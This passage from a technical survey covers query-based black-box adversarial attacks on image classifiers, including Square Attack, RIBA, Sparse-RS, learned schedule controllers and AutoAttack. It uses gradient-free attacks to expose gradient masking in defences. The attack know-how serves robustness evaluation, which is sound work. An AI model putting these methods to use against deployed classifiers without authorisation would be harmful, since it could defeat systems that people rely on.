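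These savings depend on a good surrogate. In both studies, the surrogates were trained on the same kind of images as the target, which a real attacker may not be able to arrange. A robustness evaluator who has the target's weights can use its true gradients and has little need for a surrogate.

### Rivals from 2025 and 2026

RIBA (Krone et al., 2026) is a reinforcement-learning attack that needs no surrogate. For each image, it trains a small neural network to predict how close a perturbation comes to causing a misclassification, then uses this network to improve the distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. RIBA is closer to gradient estimation than to direct search, because it follows the gradient of a learned approximation to the target's loss.

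Krone and colleagues compared it with Square Attack under L-infinity limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
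| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA's advantage is clearest on the CIFAR-10 model, but Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that model and ran Square Attack with its suggested settings. On ViT-B/16, the paper's abstract reports that RIBA needs 22.5% fewer queries at the median. However, its average query count is 52% higher, so attacking all 1,000 images would take many more queries in total.

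Square Attack's higher median on ViT-B/16 may be due to its striped initialization, which was designed for convolutional networks. RIBA also does better on hard images, averaging 2,069 queries on the most difficult 5% for Inception v3, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

Query counts leave out the computation an attack does on the tester's own machine. For each query, RIBA updates its distribution 120 times and its network 40 times, whereas Square Attack only draws a square. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time alongside queries, but Krone and colleagues give no running times. RIBA is attractive when a service accepts several images per call. In a test on CIFAR-10, sending eight candidates per call cut the average number of calls from 107 to 24 but raised the total number of queries to about 190.

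Superpixel Attack, from Oe and colleagues (2025), is a stronger rival to Square Attack on robust ImageNet models. It beat Parsimonious on every robust model they tested, and Parsimonious was slightly ahead of Square Attack on most of them. RIBA matched PGD's 18% success rate on 100 images against a robust CIFAR-10 model, but Krone and colleagues didn't run Square Attack in that test.

### Which method for which task

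| Task | Method to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, fixed L-infinity or L2 radius, normally trained model | Square Attack | strong |
| Untargeted, fixed L-infinity radius, robust ImageNet model | Superpixel Attack, with Square Attack as a check | one large comparison |
| Targeted, fixed L-infinity radius | Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss | good, but from one model |
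| Targeted, fixed L2 radius | Bandits, then Square Attack on the failures | weak, from 200 images |
| Smallest perturbation | an attack that estimates gradients | indirect |
| Only the top class and its probability visible | Sign Flip Attack | one preliminary test |
| Good surrogate available | GFCS for L2, or surrogate examples followed by Square Attack | strong for similar training data |
| Few calls, several images per call | RIBA | one test on CIFAR-10 |

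## Adapting the search to other budgets, norms and architectures

Andriushchenko and colleagues set Square Attack's size schedule by hand, and a schedule that suits one query budget can be a poor choice for another. AutoAttack uses its own version, which starts with squares covering 80% of the image and shrinks them more slowly. Yatsura and colleagues compared the two schedules on 16 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On all 16 models, the AutoAttack schedule gave the lower robust accuracy with 500 queries, and the original schedule did with 5,000.

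The size of the squares probably explains the reversal. By the end of a 500-query run on a 32-pixel-wide image, the original schedule has shrunk the squares to single pixels, while AutoAttack's are still 10 pixels wide. After 5,000 queries, AutoAttack's squares are still 3 or 4 pixels wide, which is too coarse for the last corrections.

A setting tuned on normally trained models can also work poorly on robust ones. Yatsura and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a radius of 4/255, using the original schedule with its recommended starting $p$ of 0.05. After 500 queries, this had lowered accuracy only from 63.4% to 59.8%, while the AutoAttack schedule had lowered it to 54.6%.

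### Learning the schedule from another model

Yatsura and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with two small neural networks, called controllers, that choose the size and colour of each square during the attack. Their version, Meta Square Attack, keeps the striped start, the random positions and the rule of accepting only improvements.

The size controller takes two numbers as input. One is the share of the query budget already used, on a logarithmic scale. The other is a running measure of how often recent squares improved the loss:

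$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1 - \gamma)\frac{r_t}{0.25}, \qquad R_0 = 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square helped and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results lose weight. $R_t$ stays near 1 if a quarter of the squares help, and settles near 0.4 if only one in ten does. The controller turns the two inputs into a side length between 1 pixel and the width of the image.

The colour controller keeps a separate success measure for each of the eight colours and converts these measures into probabilities. Every colour has a minimum probability, so the attack never stops trying any of them.

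Training the controllers requires a model with known weights. Yatsura and colleagues used a ResNet-18 they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and ran 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 images. They computed how the loss after each step would change if the square were slightly larger or its colour more likely, then adjusted the controllers to increase the total improvement made during the attack.

Two obstacles made this harder than ordinary training. A side length in whole pixels has no useful derivative, so during training they allowed fractional sizes, with a one-pixel border that blends the old and new colours. Gradients through thousands of steps would be extremely noisy, so they trained each step to maximise its own immediate gain. The controllers therefore never learn to accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later.

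Once trained, the controllers need only the query count and the record of which squares helped, so a tester can use them on a model that returns nothing but scores.

### What the controllers gain

The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was under Meta Square Attack than under the better of the two hand-made schedules on the 16 RobustBench models.

| Query budget | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
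|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The controllers do about as well with 500 queries as the original schedule does with 1,000. At 5,000 queries, five times the training budget, the advantage nearly disappears. The largest improvement Yatsura and colleagues found on these models was 5.6 points. The figure of up to 20% in the paper's abstract comes from other tasks.

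Even the improved attack falls well short of a full evaluation. On one of the 16 models, it lowered robust accuracy to 49.8% after 5,000 queries, while the leaderboard lists 43.21%.

The size controller accounts for most of the gain. On a model with 80.0% robust accuracy under the better hand-made schedule at 500 queries, learned sizes alone lowered this to 76.9%, and learned colours added nothing. But at 5,000 queries, learned sizes alone were no better than the original schedule, and learned colours contributed 0.4 points. The size controller shrinks the squares more slowly while many of them are helping, which no fixed schedule can do. On the one model where Yatsura and colleagues recorded the colours, the colour controller chose black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% if all colours were equally likely.

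The controllers also transfer to other datasets, though the evidence is weaker. On two robust ImageNet models, robust accuracy was 1.2 to 2.3 points lower with the controllers than with the AutoAttack schedule, but the standard errors were around one point. In targeted attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50, the controllers cut the share of images that withstood 5,000 queries from 34.4% to 12.1%. The only baseline in that comparison was the original schedule with a starting $p$ of 0.01, a value Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for runs of up to 100,000 queries, so the baseline was probably weak.

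The size controller needs retraining when the norm changes. On five L2-robust CIFAR-10 models with 5,000 queries, the size controller trained for L-infinity did slightly worse than the AutoAttack schedule on every model. A size controller trained for L2, combined with the L-infinity colour controller, beat that schedule by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

### When only a few pixels may change

Some threat models limit where the image can change instead of how much. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applied random search to three of them: a fixed number of pixels anywhere, a square patch, and a frame around the border. The attacker may give the permitted pixels any valid colour. Random search suits such limits because it only has to generate candidates that obey them.

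For scattered pixels, the attack starts with $k$ random pixels, each set to one of the eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white. Each step restores some of these to their original values and recolours the same number of others. The attack keeps the swap if the margin falls. With $k = 150$, it swaps about 22 pixels at first and 2 by the end of the budget, much as Square Attack shrinks its squares.

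On ImageNet, with a limit of 50 changed pixels (0.1% of the image) and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% of images against VGG-16-BN and 94.6% against ResNet-50. The median number of queries, counting failures, was 88 for VGG-16-BN and 150 for ResNet-50. A version of PGD adapted to the pixel limit, using estimated gradients, succeeded on 49.1% and 38.0% of images, respectively.

Sparse-RS even beat white-box PGD on VGG-16-BN, with an error rate of 98.2% against 87.0%. These rates include images that the model already misclassified. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to all pixels, so it is a poor guide to choosing which 50 pixels to change by a large amount. Evaluations of robustness to sparse changes should therefore include random search, even when the evaluator has full access to the model.

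Croce and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classifier with $d$ binary features. If the search swaps one feature per step, the expected number of queries needed to collect $k$ features from among the $m$ most useful is less than

$$(d - k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m - k}.$$

For $d$ = 150,528 and $k$ = 150, fewer than 10,000 queries are enough when $m$ is 16,000, about a tenth of the features. Measuring every feature separately would take 150,528 queries. The search needs fewer because it accepts good features instead of requiring the best. The bound holds only approximately for neural networks, near an image where the network is close to linear.

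### Patches, frames and the shape of the proposals

The attack alternates between moving and repainting a patch, but only repaints a frame. Croce and colleagues tried three ways of repainting: SignHunter's flips, Square Attack's squares, and new proposals designed for each shape. Each cell gives the success rate on VGG-16-BN, then on ResNet-50, with 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

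| Permitted area | Estimated gradients | SignHunter | Square Attack | New proposals | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 patch, untargeted | 55.1%, 40.6% | 82.6%, 75.3% | 85.6%, 78.5% | 87.8%, 79.5% | 98.3%, 82.2% |
| 40 by 40 patch, targeted | 23.9%, 18.4% | 63.6%, 48.6% | 70.9%, 53.7% | 72.7%, 55.6% | 99.4%, 94.8% |
| 2-pixel frame, untargeted | 57.6%, 70.6% | 79.9%, 88.7% | 77.8%, 80.7% | 90.2%, 94.0% | 100%, 100% |
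| 3-pixel frame, targeted | 16.1%, 40.6% | 52.0%, 73.2% | 32.9%, 47.5% | 65.7%, 88.0% | 100%, 100% |

Inside a patch, the new proposals do only one or two points better than ordinary squares. They start from random squares instead of stripes and change single colour channels near the end.

Frames are different because a square must fit entirely inside the permitted area, which limits it to 3 pixels wide in a 3-pixel frame. The new proposals allow larger squares that partly overlap the frame, and recolour only the overlap. Together with a random start and late single-channel changes, this nearly doubles the targeted success rate. Random search still misses many successful patches and frames, as the white-box column shows, so it can't replace a gradient attack here.

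### Do squares suit vision transformers?

Square Attack's designers justified squares by counting how many small convolution filters they cover, an argument that doesn't apply directly to vision transformers. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) still justifies squares by the special vulnerability of convolutional networks. It keeps the squares but replaces random search with a small population of candidates, and reports fewer queries and more successes than with its earlier proposals without squares. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists large variation between architectures among Square Attack's shortcomings, but this is a general remark about the method.

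In tests on ViT-B/16 by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on almost every image, so squares clearly can fool a normally trained transformer. The median number of queries was about three times as high as on the convolutional Inception v3, but the averages were close, so the transformer seems harder to fool on typical images, though not overall.

Krone and colleagues blame the starting stripes. The ResNet-50 ablation offers some support for this, because there too the starting pattern affected the median much more than the average. But the two ImageNet models differ in more than architecture, and the explanation remains a conjecture until someone runs both starting patterns on the same transformer.

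Another possible problem is that ViT-B/16 first divides the image into patches 16 pixels wide. A square must be at least 31 pixels wide to be sure of covering a whole patch, and with the usual ImageNet settings the squares become narrower than that after 50 queries. These experiments also didn't test whether this slows the attack. The results with learned controllers don't settle the question, because Yatsura and colleagues attacked only convolutional models.

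*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) tested a newer architecture, which learns curves where ordinary networks learn single weights, against Square Attack, SimBA, NES and white-box attacks. Large Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were markedly more robust than conventional networks of similar size, but small and medium ones were not consistently so. The comparison assumes that each attack suits both architectures equally well. If square-shaped perturbations work poorly on the new architecture, it will look more robust than it is, so the white-box results are an important check.

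### Other outputs and other data

A score-based attack works by improving a single number, so a tester can apply it to other tasks by defining a suitable number. Croce and colleagues did this for a universal patch, which is meant to make a model assign any image to a chosen class. They added up the target class's cross-entropy loss over 30 training images and kept changes that lowered the total. With Square Attack's squares, a 50 by 50 patch succeeded on 72.9% of unseen images on VGG-16-BN, compared with 45.8% for the best gradient estimator. The budget was 100,000 steps, or 3 million queries, because each step evaluates 30 images.

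They also attacked a malware detector whose input is 545,333 yes-or-no features of an Android app. Removing a feature might break the app, so the search could only add features, up to 80 or 160. It outperformed attacks that estimate gradients, most clearly at low query counts.

Segmentation gave a much worse result. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that outlines objects in an image. They tried to invert the mask so that the model would select everything except the person. They measured the overlap between the masks before and after the attack, calculated as the area in both divided by the area in either. A successful attack brings this overlap close to zero.

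On 100 images, SimBA left an average overlap of 67% to 68%, even though it changed some pixel values by most of their range. A white-box attack reduced the overlap to between 1.4% and 5.7% with changes too small to see. Adversarial images therefore existed close to the originals and SimBA failed to find them, although Jankowski and colleagues describe the model as resistant to black-box attacks. Inverting a mask requires changing the output at thousands of pixels, which is probably much harder for single SimBA steps than changing one label.

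### What to retune

A tester should adjust the size schedule first. On a robust model, it's worth running both the original and the AutoAttack schedule and counting an image as robust only if both fail. Any adversarial example inside the ball is valid, whichever schedule finds it, but the report should state the combined query budget. Learned controllers are worth the extra work below about 2,500 queries, but at 5,000 they offer little on CIFAR-10.

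If the permitted area changes, the proposals should change too, as with the frames. On a transformer, a quick first experiment is to replace the stripes with random signs and compare the medians. For a new kind of output, a tester who has the model's weights should run a white-box attack on the same objective before treating a failed search as evidence of robustness.

The acceptance rule, the margin loss for untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy loss for targeted ones need no adjustment, and Sparse-RS uses all three unchanged. The step size should still decrease gradually. When Croce and colleagues kept the number of swapped pixels constant, small swaps raised the median number of queries and large swaps lowered the success rate.

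Further fine-tuning rarely helps. Sparse-RS performed about equally well with initial swap settings from 0.1 to 0.4. For patches, the balance between moving and repainting matters only at one extreme. On VGG-16-BN, the success rate stayed between 86.8% and 87.8% with one to nine repaints per move, but fell to 76.8% with nine moves per repaint.

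## Checking for gradient masking

White-box attacks often fail when a model masks its gradients, which can make a weak model look robust. To check for masking, an evaluator runs a strong white-box attack and a gradient-free attack on the same images, with the same norm and epsilon. If the gradient-free attack fools the model on an image where the white-box attack failed, the robust accuracy measured with the white-box attack is too high.

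The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because totals can hide gradient masking. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images survive PGD and 550 survive Square Attack. PGD looks stronger, but if Square Attack broke 80 of the images that survived PGD, robust accuracy is at most 42%, not 50%. There should be very few such images, since a white-box attack has more information. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gradient-free attacks that beat white-box ones are strong evidence of masking. They aren't proof, because PGD may also have failed by using too few steps or an unsuitable step size. The 42% limit holds either way, since one query confirms that an adversarial example works.

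If a gradient-free attack breaks no new images, that is much weaker evidence against gradient masking than a success would be for it, because the attack may simply be too weak for the model. The evaluator can check this roughly by running the attack on the images that PGD broke. If Square Attack fails on most of those too, its failure on the others is almost no evidence against masking.

### An MNIST model outside its training ball

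Andriushchenko and colleagues ran this comparison on several models and defences from 2018 and 2019, now mostly of historical interest. The clearest case is an MNIST classifier that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under L2 limits instead. They ran Square Attack once and allowed each black-box attack up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy.

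| L2 radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | SimBA | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts overstates robust accuracy by at least 33.6 percentage points. A reader could suspect this from the PGD columns alone, because each tenfold increase in starts lowers accuracy by another 15 to 18 points. The attack was therefore still far from the lowest accuracy it could reach.

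At a radius of 2.0, Bandits, SimBA and SignHunter all did worse than PGD with 100 starts. An evaluator who compared PGD only with these three attacks would have seen no sign of masking, although robust accuracy was at most 16.7%.

### Why SimBA and SignHunter missed it

SignHunter has to spread an L2 perturbation evenly over the image, so with a limit of 2.5 it could change each pixel by only about 0.09. The model had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so every perturbation SignHunter could try was well within the range where the model was robust.

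SimBA can make large changes to single pixels, but it can't undo them. After searching over its settings, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it in the pixel basis with a step size of 0.5, so only 25 full steps fit within a limit of 2.5. In their tests, this made its success rate level off on ImageNet. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, so SimBA runs out of directions there after at most 1,568 queries and can't use the rest of its query budget.

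Square Attack's L2 version can concentrate the perturbation in a small window and later move it elsewhere. Misleading gradients don't affect Square Attack, SimBA or SignHunter, but SimBA and SignHunter explored too little of the ball to be useful tests for masking.

### Logit pairing, logit squeezing and post-averaging

Clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing (LSQ) are defences from 2018. CLP penalises differences between the logits of pairs of training images, and LSQ penalises large logits. Earlier work had broken both, but needed up to 10,000 PGD restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same models with one run of Square Attack, using a limit of 20,000 queries and a starting $p$ of 0.3. The L-infinity radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

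| Model | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100) | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

Square Attack comes within about two percentage points of the heavily restarted PGD on the two CLP models and beats it on one LSQ model. On the other LSQ model, it leaves 7.2% accuracy where PGD leaves 1.7%, so it reveals the masking but still overestimates the model's robustness. It also needs far less computation on MNIST. Even at 20 steps per restart, PGD's 10,000 restarts would take 200,000 gradient steps per image.

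The post-averaging defence, from 2019, samples points on several spheres around the image and averages the model's outputs. Its designers measured robustness with PGD. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, PGD left 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, while Square Attack left 15.8% and 0.4%. Randomness in a defence often defeats score-based attacks, but here averaging probably kept the scores steady enough for Square Attack to compare them.

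### Models that white-box attacks had already tested hard

The gap is much smaller on two adversarially trained MNIST models under the L-infinity limit of 0.3 that they were trained for. One is the Madry model again, and the other uses TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. Researchers had been attacking both for some time with no limit on computation.

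Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run (a million per image), and counted the attack as successful if any run worked. Robust accuracy under attack was 88.25% on the Madry model, where the best earlier result was 88.13%, and 92.58% on the TRADES model, where the best earlier result was 93.33%.

The TRADES result means that, out of 10,000 test images, Square Attack broke at least 75 that the best white-box attack had missed. The earlier bound was therefore too high, but a difference this small could come from unlucky starting points and is weak evidence of masking. On the Madry model, Square Attack broke 12 fewer images in total than the white-box attack, but we can't tell from the totals whether it broke any that the white-box attack missed.

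The main text of the paper gives a $p$ of 0.8 for these runs, which makes the first squares 25 pixels wide, but the supplement gives 0.3 for all MNIST models, which makes them 15 pixels wide. Anyone repeating the runs should try both starting sizes.

### A denoiser that hides the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that gradient masking still misleads evaluators. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Every part of the combined model is differentiable, and the denoiser barely changes the image. They used an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

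| Attack | ResNet-18 with denoiser, CIFAR-10 | ViT with denoiser, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 79% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 48% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% | 62% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 21% |
| PGD that bypasses the denoiser | 0% | 0% |

The last attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. It runs the image through the whole model but, when computing the gradient, replaces the part that interferes with gradients with a simpler function. The denoiser here changes the image so little that the attack can leave it out of the gradient computation.

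Square Attack exposed the gradient masking on both models, but finite differences exposed it only on the small images. On ImageNet, finite differences left the model with 62% accuracy and were weaker than the gradient attacks they were supposed to check.

Accuracy measured with Square Attack can still be much too high. Boytsov and colleagues added a denoiser to a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The model's accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks and 41.0% when Square Attack was used as well. It was only 15.2% on adversarial examples made on the classifier without the denoiser and then transferred to the full model.

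Square Attack revealed almost none of the masking in an ensemble that picked one of three such models at random for each query. Accuracy was 92.4% under the gradient attacks, 90.8% when Square Attack was added, and 18.2% under the transfer attack. Two successive queries may reach different models, so a lower margin doesn't reliably mean a better adversarial image.

A control experiment would have revealed that Square Attack's failure on the masked ensemble did not show that the ensemble was robust. On a random ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18 models with no denoisers, PGD reduced accuracy to 2%, but Square Attack reduced it only to 76%, missing most of the images that PGD could break.

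### Attacks with different limits

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of using the usual loss. Under PGD, a six-layer network's accuracy was 5.00% with ordinary training and 55.77% with theirs. The limits in the PGD and AutoAttack tests don't match, but in AutoAttack's results the accuracies after Square Attack were 11.6% and 11.96%, so the advantage had vanished.

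The PGD attack had an L2 limit of 7.0, while the paper describes Square Attack as an L-infinity attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so every image within an L-infinity distance of $7/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 32/255, of the original is also within PGD's L2 limit. If Square Attack used the usual radius of 8/255, PGD's limit allowed every adversarial example that Square Attack could find.

Square Attack accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. AutoAttack's first gradient attack had already lowered accuracy to 16.71%, and the later columns appear to be cumulative, so most of the false robustness came from relying on plain PGD. The gradients were also suspicious. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps was about 0.8 with ordinary training but about −0.2 with the new method, so successive steps partly undid each other.

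### What to run next

The next step depends on which images each attack breaks.

| Result | What to run next |
|---|---|
| The gradient-free attack breaks images that the white-box attack missed | Verify those images, then a stronger white-box attack, then transfer or BPDA |
| It breaks nothing new, but breaks most of the images that the white-box attack broke | More white-box steps and restarts, and a transfer attack |
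| It breaks nothing new and misses most of the images that the white-box attack broke | More queries or a different gradient-free attack |
| Both attacks fail on most images | Tests with a known answer, then an adaptive attack |

If a score-based attack breaks images that the gradient-based attack did not, the evaluator should save the adversarial examples and check their perturbation size and predicted class with a separate script. An early version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reported incorrect results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large. Once verified, the new examples lower robust accuracy immediately, even if the evaluator doesn't yet know why the gradient-based attack missed them.

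To find the cause, the evaluator should first replace plain PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of its failures to a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$, the gradient of that loss is

$$-(1 - p_y)\nabla f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla f_k.$$

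When the probabilities saturate at 1 and 0, as in the ballot classifiers, every term in the gradient is nearly zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing the prediction. Croce and Hein found that this alone made PGD effective on one CIFAR-10 defence. Their Auto-PGD attack adjusts its own step size, and they pair it with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

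If the stronger attack closes the gap, the problem was easy to fix. If not, the evaluator should remove or approximate the part of the model that seems responsible, or transfer adversarial examples from a similar model that lacks that part.

If the gradient-free attack breaks no image that PGD missed, the result is mildly reassuring, provided the attack did well on the images that PGD broke. Doubling the number of PGD steps or adding restarts should then change little. If the attack did badly on those images, another gradient-free attack may do better. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports gradient masking in two test-time defences, one revealed by Square Attack and the other by RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels. The paper treats Square Attack's weaker result against its own defences as a sign that their gradients are sound. That inference is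 unsafe on its own, but the paper also plots smooth loss surfaces.

**If both attacks fail**, the simplest test with a known answer is to raise epsilon until the attacker can replace the whole image, at which point accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, an iterative gradient attack with no effective limit on the perturbation still left one ballot classifier with 16% accuracy, which could only mean the attack was failing. Boytsov and colleagues' models with denoisers also kept some accuracy at the maximum epsilon.

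A more demanding test retrains the model's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one for every image, but the original evaluation of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence found them for only 60%. The defence had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, but adaptive attacks reduced this to about 11%. These attacks replaced the defence's unusual way of combining predictions with a plain average, averaged gradients over its randomness, and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the full model.

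No fixed list of attacks can replace this last step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of which came with their own adaptive evaluations. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

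## Square Attack as the fourth part of AutoAttack

In 2020, most papers that proposed a defence tested it only with PGD or a weaker related attack. Later attacks had broken so many of these defences that, according to Croce and Hein, nobody could judge a new defence without an independent test. Even papers that tried to follow published guidelines often overstated robustness, because they used a poor step size, a loss whose gradient vanished, or only one kind of attack.

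Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run four attacks with fixed settings, so the result shouldn't depend on how well the evaluator tunes them. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence, and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### What each attack adds

**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the L-infinity ball. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best image so far.

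**APGD-T** uses the same steps with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and tries nine target classes in turn. These are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. For a target $t$, the attack maximises

$$-\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $f_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest logit. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10, the target has 7, and the next two classes have 4 and 2. The loss is −3/7. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/700, which is the same, so large logits can't make the gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy.

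**FAB-T**, the targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves toward the nearest point on it, and repeats from the new position. It also tries nine targets. FAB-T needs the gradients of the logits, but Croce and Hein report that it can work on some models with masked gradients.

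Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that uses no gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that black-box attacks also test a model against something unlike its training, since most adversarial training uses PGD-type attacks.

The choice of the other attacks in AutoAttack depended partly on Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD beat the untargeted one on almost every model, but on MNIST the untargeted version was usually better. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version anyway, because Square Attack was stronger than both on MNIST. Removing Square Attack therefore also removes the attack meant to cover targeted APGD's weakness on MNIST.

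### Settings for Square Attack

AutoAttack gives Square Attack one run of 5,000 queries per image, with a starting $p$ of 0.8. It halves $p$ at the query counts designed for a 10,000-query run. AutoAttack's code doesn't specify a loss, so the attack uses its default. In the version that Torchattacks adapted from the AutoAttack repository, the default is the margin loss.

These settings are the same for every dataset and probably suit ImageNet badly. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are still 18 pixels wide when the queries run out if the schedule includes the halving at 500 queries, and 25 pixels wide if it doesn't.

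The model must return logits. If it returns probabilities instead, the DLR loss no longer protects against saturation.

### A worked count

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order. Each attack receives only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

| Stage | Images attacked | Newly misclassified | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
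| Unaltered images | none | 100 | 900 |
| APGD-CE | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| APGD-T | 600 | 40 | 560 |
| FAB-T | 560 | 0 | 560 |
| Square Attack | 560 | 1 | 559 |

Robust accuracy is 559 out of 1,000, or 55.9%. Square Attack, the last step, uses up to 5,000 queries on each of 560 images, or 2.8 million in total, and finds an adversarial example for one of them. APGD-CE finds adversarial examples for 300 images with at most 180,000 passes through the model. Each of its 100 steps per image takes one forward pass (to compute the scores) and one backward pass (to compute the gradient).

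The order of the attacks hardly affects the final accuracy, because an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. But the order determines which attack is credited with each image. Even if Square Attack could break 250 of the 900 images by itself, the table would credit it with only one if the earlier attacks had already broken the other 249. The last row measures only what Square Attack adds to the other three.

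The package's individual mode runs every attack on the full test set, which shows how each one does by itself.

### Standard, plus and rand

The package has three main versions, and Croce and Hein include Square Attack in two of them.

| Version | Gradient-based attacks | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | APGD-CE with one run; APGD-T and FAB-T with nine targets each | 5,000 queries |
| Plus | untargeted APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and FAB with five restarts each; APGD-T and FAB-T with nine targets each | 5,000 queries |
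| Rand | untargeted APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, averaging 20 gradients per step | none |

The rand version of AutoAttack is for models whose output varies on the same input. In 2020, Croce and Hein also tried a modified Square Attack on such models. It accepted a square only if the average loss over 20 forward passes fell, and it stopped after 1,000 iterations. One randomised ensemble was 78.61% accurate under this attack and 48.81% accurate under APGD-CE.

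Readers of an evaluation should therefore check which version it used. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which introduced the defence described in the previous section, used all four attacks for its full development tests. For the final evaluation it switched to rand, which it described as the hardest method possible. Rand averages out randomness, but it contains no gradient-free attack, so it can't provide the comparison that might reveal masking.

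Since September 2021, the package has also automatically checked for models that the standard version may not suit. One check measures how much Square Attack lowers accuracy after the other attacks have run, since a clear drop at this last step is a possible sign of gradient masking.

### The 2020 evaluation

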